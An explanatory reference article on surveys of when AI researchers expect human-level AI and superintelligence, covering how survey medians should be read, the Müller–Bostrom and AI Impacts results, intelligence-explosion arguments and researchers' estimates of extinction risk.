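# Surveys of when AI researchers expect superintelligence, and the gap between expectation and preparation

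## The events being forecast and the question of preparation

Surveys ask artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when they expect machines to equal or surpass human beings. The answers usually reach the public as a single year, such as 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined researchers' answers from late 2023 into a forecast of a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A researcher who was thirty at the time of the survey will be fifty-four that year, with ten or more years of work left.

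Critics find the calm around such dates strange. The *Time* journalist Will Henshall recounts that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has likened it to answering an alien civilisation's notice of arrival in 30 to 50 years with an out-of-office reply. The complaint is that such a notice would mobilise the world, while AI researchers' forecasts of similar dates have not. Whether this is fair depends a good deal on what the researchers forecast. The surveys cover several different events, and a year such as 2047 is a point on a probability curve, which is a weaker claim than an announced arrival.

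### Superintelligence, AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition repeated in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). A program that beats everyone only at Go does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

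Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence and is harder to define. Broadly, it means AI that can do most intellectual or economic work at human level, but definitions differ on which humans and which work. Genewein and colleagues use the median person and most "cognitive" tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists that definition and many competing ones, including a commercial definition that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, according to press reports, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. There is also no standard way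 to measure how close AI is to any of these thresholds. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose one that would compare a system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition.

The remaining two terms come from a series of surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its collaborators. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which someone could build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents are told to disregard anything for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting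 on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A forecast of FAOL could therefore be correct even if hospitals went on employing nurses for decades afterward.

Some of these events could occur without the others. A system might do all the work of an office, including drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software and dealing with customers, yet be unable to turn a patient in bed or find a vein. It would very probably be AGI on the median-human, cognitive-task definition. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much of the economy's valuable work is done at a desk. It would not be HLMI, because turning a patient is a task, and it would not bring about FAOL, because nursing is an occupation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism of definitions limited to cognitive tasks, which seem to leave out physical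 ones such as walking.

If the same system became far better than the best lawyers, scientists and engineers but no better at manual work, it would be a superintelligence, but full automation of labor (FAOL) would still not have happened. The four events therefore have no fixed order, and a late date for FAOL is not evidence that the forecaster expects superintelligence late.

HLMI and FAOL should be similar milestones, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents may still interpret them differently, for instance by picturing physical work when a question mentions occupations, or by considering when employers would actually replace their staff. The meaning of HLMI has also changed. Müller and Bostrom earlier used it for a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, which is a much easier test than doing every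 task better and more cheaply. One expert replied to them that it was unclear what a typical human is. Because the definitions differ, HLMI dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

Both HLMI questions also require respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who thinks a large war is likely must ignore that risk when answering, and would presumably give a later date without the instruction.

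### What a median year means

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, often with a date, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, we can check whether it rained on about three in ten of them. Superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check a single forecast of it this way. The number is best read as the odds at which the forecaster would be willing to bet.

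The probabilities someone gives that an event will have happened by each date form a curve. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. The curve below is invented for illustration and starts at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened | Added since the row above |
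|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2045 | 50% | 40 points |
| 2085 | 90% | 40 points |
| Later, or never | – | 10 points |

The median year of 2045 means that this forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event happening by then. If the 40 percentage points between 2030 and 2045 are spread evenly, each year gets fewer than three, so the forecaster should consider it very unlikely that the event will happen in 2045 itself. The forecaster also gives a 10% chance that it will happen within the next four years. If 2045 passes without the event, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because it placed the other half of the probability after that date.

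The median also differs from the most likely year. On the invented curve, each year from 2031 to 2045 has about 2.7 percentage points of probability and each later year has one, so the most likely years come before the median. This is common when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and it has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of superhuman AI that many readers took for a prediction of the date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

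The median date of a forecast moves later as years pass without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else about AI. Suppose a forecast gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, a 40% chance from 2031 to 2045, and a 1% chance in each of the five years after that. Its median is 2045. If 2030 ends without the event, 90 of the original 100 percentage points remain, so the new median comes after 45 of them, in 2050. If a group's median stays the same from one survey to the next, its members have therefore, in effect, moved towards expecting the event sooner.

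In this literature, "median year" can also mean the middle answer among respondents. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the event, and published the middle answer. Grace and colleagues averaged respondents' whole probability curves and reported the year when the average reaches 50%. The two methods can give different years for the same respondents.

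For planners, the early part of the curve may matter more than its midpoint. Suppose it takes ten years to pass a law, train inspectors and test emergency procedures, and that the work starts at the end of 2026. The invented curve gives about a 26% chance that the event comes before the work is finished, even though the median is nineteen years away. Genewein and colleagues write more generally that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties become very wide ones, and a mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

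### Timing, danger and preparation

The surveys ask separately about when superintelligence will come, how dangerous it will be, and what should be done about it, although people often argue as if the date settled the other two questions. In one question, Müller and Bostrom asked what year HLMI would arrive. In another, they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. AI Impacts asks about timing and outcomes in much the same way, and also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with what it does now.

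Researchers' views on when superintelligence will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and what to do about it can vary independently. A researcher who expects it in 2080, but thinks it could be lethal and would take fifty years to make safe, has a stronger reason to start work today than one who expects it in 2035 and thinks it will be benign. People who agree on both the date and the danger can still disagree about the remedy. One may want a halt, while another fears that a halt would give the lead to a less careful developer.

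In Russell's complaint, preparation means the money, staff, legal powers, plans and tested procedures that people put in place before the event because they expect it. A company that hires engineers to build a more capable model sooner isn't preparing in this sense, because it is spending to bring the event about.

A rough sum shows how little of the case for preparing rests on the date. Preparation pays if

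p × L × r > C

where *p* is the chance that the event comes within the planning period, *L* the loss if nobody is ready, *r* the share of that loss which preparation would prevent, and *C* its cost. A survey median bears only on *p*. Take the 26% from the invented curve and suppose that preparation would prevent a tenth of the loss. It is then worth paying up to 2.6% of the loss. A reader who thinks superintelligence harmless sets *L* near zero, and no date, however close, will change the result.

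The strongest argument for waiting concerns *r*. Safety methods designed for the wrong kind of machine may be useless, and the right kind becomes easier to recognise as it gets nearer. This is a fair point about some technical research, but it applies less to training inspectors or creating legal powers, which takes years whatever the machine is like. In the interview with Henshall, Russell asked "which happens first?", the arrival of general-purpose AI or knowing how to make it safe, and a timeline survey estimates only the date of arrival.

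Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. The respondents' familiarity with the technology still makes their guesses about timing useful, but it gives them much less of an advantage in judging how a ministry should spend its budget.

### AI in December 2026

Older forecasts should be read against what AI can now do. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, and mention the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it while working with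 Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), but the definition above requires more than success in one field.

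AI has also begun to speed up AI research. This matters for forecasts because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities in AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their organisation, the evaluator METR, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace and, more tentatively, that AI assistance accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. The first estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with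 clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Forecasters disagree about how relevant METR's estimate is to superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to bring forward their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with only AIs than with only the best human researchers. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the estimate as evidence about automating AI research, but not about the next step, AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR did not study that step, and sceptics of short timelines think it may depend on data from fields outside AI research,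 which are slow to collect. Even AI that reached that level could merely equal the best experts, while superintelligence has to exceed them greatly.

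## What researchers have said about superintelligence itself

Surveys of AI researchers nearly always ask when machines will reach roughly human level, and few ask about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom list several early examples. In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American colleagues on when computers would show adult human intelligence. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% thought it would take more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never". A published "median for superintelligence" therefore usually combines two estimates, one of when human-level AI will arrive and one of how long superintelligence will take after that.

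Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few people who have asked researchers directly about superintelligence. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's American association, sent his one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with long records of achievement. Etzioni used Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

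Etzioni presented this as evidence against Bostrom because he considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the result was just what one would expect from Bostrom's own data. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, but did not think the risk could be ignored. The categories are also too coarse to settle much, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500. The survey shows that the median answer was later than 2041, but not how much later.

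### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Müller and Bostrom asked about both human-level AI and the lag between it and superintelligence. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

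| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
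| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Every figure after the number of replies is a median. HLMI here has an older definition that is easier to meet: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The lag between HLMI and superintelligence therefore starts sooner than under the AI Impacts definition, so one would expect it to be longer.

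Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that within 2 years, and within 30 years, of its arrival there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is close to superintelligence but not the same, since "most professions" is a narrower range than nearly every intellectual field, and some professions are manual.

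In the abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the 50% date for HLMI as "around 2040-2050", a range that includes the pooled median and the later medians of three of the groups. The pooled figures depend heavily on participants at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. These participants also gave the highest probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, 90%, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. Quoting the pooled 75% as the view of AI experts therefore gives considerable weight to people who had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI.

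Two of the groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and people who thought the subject confused may have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, declined, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To test for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than was typical for that group, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

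The dates also leave out respondents who ticked "never", which 4.1% did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question. Counting those answers as very late dates would make the 90% date later than 2075.

On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run. The average was about 35% for the two conference groups and about 20% for the Greek association and the most-cited authors. Dafoe and Russell report that even among the most-cited authors who replied, more than half gave such an outcome at least a 15% chance.

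### Why the medians cannot simply be added

A reader who wants a date for superintelligence might take the pooled 2040, add 30 years, and conclude that researchers saw a 75% chance by 2070. This is wrong, because the 75% applies only once HLMI exists, and HLMI had only a 50% chance of existing by 2040. The two estimates combine as

P(S ≤ t) = Σ P(H = h) × P(D ≤ t − h)

where *S* is the year of superintelligence, *H* the year of HLMI, *D* the lag between them, and the sum runs over every possible arrival year *h*. In words, we take each year in which HLMI might arrive, multiply its probability by the chance that the lag is short enough for superintelligence to come by year *t*, and add up the results.

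Suppose one person held all the pooled medians, and the probability between the stated points is spread evenly over the years. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within 30 years is 50% × 75%, or 37.5%. HLMI might also arrive after 2040 with superintelligence following sooner, which adds about 14 percentage points and brings the chance of superintelligence by 2070 to about 51%.

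Adding the two medians also gives the wrong date. On the same assumptions, the median lag is about 19 years, and adding that to 2040 gives 2059. But the combined curve is only at about 40% in 2059 and doesn't reach 50% until about 2069. The sum is too early because both estimates have long tails of late dates, so a slow step can add far more time than a quick one can save.

The 2069 median treats the 25% chance that the lag exceeds 30 years as a chance that superintelligence never comes. Müller and Bostrom did not ask about longer lags, and if the probability instead keeps accumulating at the same yearly rate after 30 years, the median moves to about 2063. The assumption matters even more for the most-cited authors, who gave only a 50% chance to a lag of 30 years or less. Their median falls in the late 2070s if the probability keeps accumulating, but if the other 50% means "never", the combined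 curve never reaches 50%.

This form of the formula also assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. But people who expect HLMI soon may well expect a short lag too, as the AGI group did, and separate medians don't show this. Müller and Bostrom published the raw answers, so it would be better to build a curve for each respondent and then combine them. Their stated aim was to gauge perceptions, "not to get well-founded predictions".

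### The intelligence-explosion questions

AI Impacts asked about the same step in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of published AI researchers. A very short lag is usually called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Randomly chosen groups of participants each received one of three questions about it.

The most general of these asked respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. The 2023 shares come from AI Impacts, and the earlier ones from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

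| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The same answers can be reported as support for the argument or as doubt about it. In 2023, 53% of respondents thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right, and 71% thought it had no better than an even chance. Only 299 people answered that year, so each share has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, and the changes between surveys may be random. An even chance that the argument is correct also differs from an even chance of an explosion, because the argument starts from AI doing nearly all research, which might never happen, and concludes only that the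 loop "could" have this effect.

Respondents also estimated the probability that, assuming HLMI will exist, global technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers in 2023 were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

The remaining question was about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". In 2023 the median estimates were a 10% chance of such machines within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions together that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

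This last question is the closest the AI Impacts surveys come to asking for a forecast of superintelligence, but its wording is loose. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more capable than a good accountant would qualify in accountancy if it cost a thousandth as much. On the other hand, "all professions" includes plumbing and surgery, which superintelligence doesn't require. A respondent could reasonably give a higher or lower number here than for superintelligence as defined in this reference.

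The median for two years was 10% in all three surveys, and the median for thirty years rose only from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, where it stayed in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when human-level AI would come but not about what would follow it. They may have had settled views on the lag, but it seems at least as likely that most had not thought much about it and chose a round number. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in October, before AI systems did much AI research, so the answers do not reflect the acceleration of the last two years.

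The 10% matters more for preparation than the 60%. If a government waited until human-level AI existed before preparing for superintelligence, the median answer implies a 10% chance that it would have two years or less to prepare.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Percentages do not show why people hold these views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at what they call frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

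Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify the other risks. Seventeen researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could adapt.

At some point in the interview, 16 of the 25 researchers expressed doubt about explosive growth. They must include at least 11 of the 20 who named the risk, so naming it did not necessarily mean expecting an imminent intelligence explosion. The two views are consistent, because a person can take precautions against something they think will probably not happen. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

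Researchers at frontier companies and academics disagreed most about the route to automated AI research. The company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement of current methods. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected current trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers.

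The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once inside, they see progress months before outsiders do, and a former laboratory researcher recalled that earlier arguments against rapid progress had "just turned out to be false". Companies also need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one PhD student thought that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations don't show which side is right. The laboratory researchers have better evidence about current systems but also more incentive to expect success.

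Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through publications on self-improving AI, relevant workshops and personal contacts, including a training programme for AI safety researchers. Because they did not choose participants at random, the 20 of 25 is not an estimate of the share of all AI researchers who hold this view. It does show that some people who build the systems share the worry, and a later statement supports this on a larger scale. According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier companies have signed a warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

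### Arguments for a short and a long lag

The case for a short lag is that AI can do AI research. Once AI systems can replace the people who improve them, a company can run many copies at once, and each improvement makes the copies better at finding the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early part of this process at the company. From 2021 to 2023 its staff wrote the code themselves, then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. The *AI 2027* scenario takes the argument furthest, going from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year.

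Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how strongly each improvement helps with the next. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^ε

where *k* is a constant. The exponent ε is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in *A* raises the rate of improvement by about ε%. If ε is exactly 1, *A* doubles at regular intervals. If it is higher, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is lower, each takes more. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take about six years if ε is 1.2, ten years if it is 1, and twenty years if it is 0.8. So quite a small difference in ε, which nobody has measured well, separates a short lag from a long one.

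*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists what could lower this elasticity. Human labour becomes a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. Data may run short, as may computing power for experiments, training new models or running the AI systems that do the research.

Human labour can limit the speed of research because research tasks depend on one another. If people still do work that used to take a tenth of a project's time, and AI cannot do the rest at the same time, even infinitely fast AI can make the project only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates improvements that get more research out of the same computers from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. Its model also allows for duplicated effort, so doubling the number of parallel researchers less than doubles the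 rate of progress. But it leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle.

An AI company can multiply its AI researchers, but they still need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, and reaches opposite answers with two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more computers. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and extra researchers achieve little unless computing power grows with them. The data are limited, and the answer depends on whether progress needs experiments on the scale of the largest AI models.

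Of the 25 interviewees, 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, weakens the claim that AI cannot contribute to very deep work. It is weaker evidence against the student's point about judging ideas, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research programme will succeed.

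METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with either a short or a long lag. A one-off doubling of speed would bring later dates forward without causing an intelligence explosion. Evidence of an explosion would be a pace that keeps rising because of AI's contributions, while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power grow no faster than before.

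Even a very fast loop inside AI research might not produce superintelligence quickly, because some other fields give much slower feedback. An AI system gets quick feedback on software, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. In biology and drug discovery, as the same PhD student pointed out, confirming that a new drug works can take months or years in a laboratory. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, and the loop may need both if computing power is the bottleneck. Better AI could plan this work well and replace some experiments with simulations, so the length of the delay depends partly on how much physical work a more intelligent system could avoid.

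## Large surveys of published AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom heard from 170 people, many of whom had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. AI Impacts has tried to reach a broader group with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series, which it sends to people who recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they had shown an interest in AGI. The 2023 wave drew 2,778 replies, making it the largest survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues knew of.

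### How the surveys work

Nobody keeps a list of active AI researchers, but they publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences, so a list of recent authors is a convenient substitute. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people at those working addresses replied.

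A list of published researchers mixes professors with PhD students who have helped with a single paper. It also omits company researchers who don't publish, some of whom know more about the most advanced systems than anyone on the list.

Participants received $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. Grace and colleagues first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, then extended the offer to everyone because the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, which makes the pay nearly $190 an hour. The high pay was meant to attract people who have no strong feelings about the subject. For the same reason, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it linked to earlier waves of the survey, where recipients could find out more.

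Each participant received a random selection of topics, so nobody answered every question. This is why the 2023 wave has 1,714 usable answers about the date of HLMI and only 774 about FAOL. The wording also varied at random. Half the participants got fixed-years questions, such as how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The fixed-years questions produced much later dates. Since participants were assigned to the two versions at random, a difference that large must come from the wording.

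Some participants evidently hurried or misunderstood the questions. About 200 of them rated an event less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

Between the first two ESPAI waves, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), about a somewhat easier milestone.

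| Survey | Authors invited | Replies | Response rate | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524 | 20% | Machines outperform the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
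| ESPAI 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |

The years in the last column are from aggregate forecasts, not the median answer. Because respondents received randomly selected topics, the forecasts are based on 259 answers in the 2016 wave and 461 in the 2022 wave, fewer than the number of people who replied to each survey.

The aggregate forecast date hardly moved until 2022, but individual researchers could have changed their forecasts considerably, because the surveys questioned mostly different people each time and AI research grew quickly in those years. A better test is to ask the same people again, which Zhang and colleagues did with part of their sample. They repeated the HLMI question to people who had answered it three years earlier, in 2016. Among those who responded, the aggregate forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

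The recontacted group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that anyone who watches AI closely will keep predicting earlier dates. It also shows how much a figure like 2061 can depend on who answers the survey.

### The dates given in October 2023

The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2029 and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median had therefore moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving one year in the previous six years. The date for a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, and was still later than the 2016 survey's date of 2025.

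The jump reflects a real change in opinion among published authors, not just the addition in 2023 of four venues whose authors might be more optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues compared the roughly 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used before, with the other participants, and found that the two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year. They also ran a statistical test that limits the influence of extreme answers, using responses from participants who got fixed-probabilities questions. They estimated the shift at about twelve and a half years, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly eight to seventeen.

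Why the HLMI forecast changed is less clear. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, two widely signed letters had warned about AI, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. Researchers may have learned something from the new systems or absorbed a change of mood. Their forecasts for specific tasks moved far less. Of the forecasts for 32 tasks in both waves, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. One would expect this if researchers had revised their general impression of the distant future more than their views of particular skills. However, the forecast for a task already expected within ten years can't move thirteen years earlier, as the HLMI forecast did, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

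Another question led to a similar date indirectly. Participants estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own specialty had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, a specialty that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. Most participants thought that progress had sped up during their careers, so a projection that assumes a constant pace should be too late for the specialty itself. But it may be too early for "every task", which is much broader than one specialty, since human-level speech recognition does little to help build a robot that can rewire a house.

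Neither citation count nor years in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. But those who took their first degree in Asia expected it about eleven years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues found a difference between Asia and North America in all three waves, but they do not explain it. The regional difference suggests that the forecasts depend on more than expertise.

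All these answers are from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. People still quote the 2047 estimate, but it reflects what published researchers thought then and should not be quoted as what they think in December 2026. The year by which they gave a 10% chance, 2027, is now next year.

### Extinction risk and safety research

Nearly all participants in the 2023 wave answered a question about outcomes. Like Müller and Bostrom's respondents, they assumed HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, here ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Fifty-eight percent of participants gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%.

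Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. It is therefore misleading to divide AI researchers into those who expect disaster and those who expect prosperity, because a large share of them thought both were possible.

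Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction more directly, in three versions given to different random groups.

| What participants estimated in 2023 | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same result, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same result from AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

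The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The first two rows are inconsistent, because they rate extinction through losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which includes it. The gap is only four percentage points and different people answered each version, so it may be due to chance. But describing a specific cause can also make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more probable. Either way, the figures are too imprecise to support strong conclusions from the difference between 5% and 10%.

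Researchers became less pessimistic between 2022 and 2023, even though they expected HLMI sooner. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%. Differences in who reached the question may explain part of the fall. Only 73% of 2022 participants finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to finish a long questionnaire about it.

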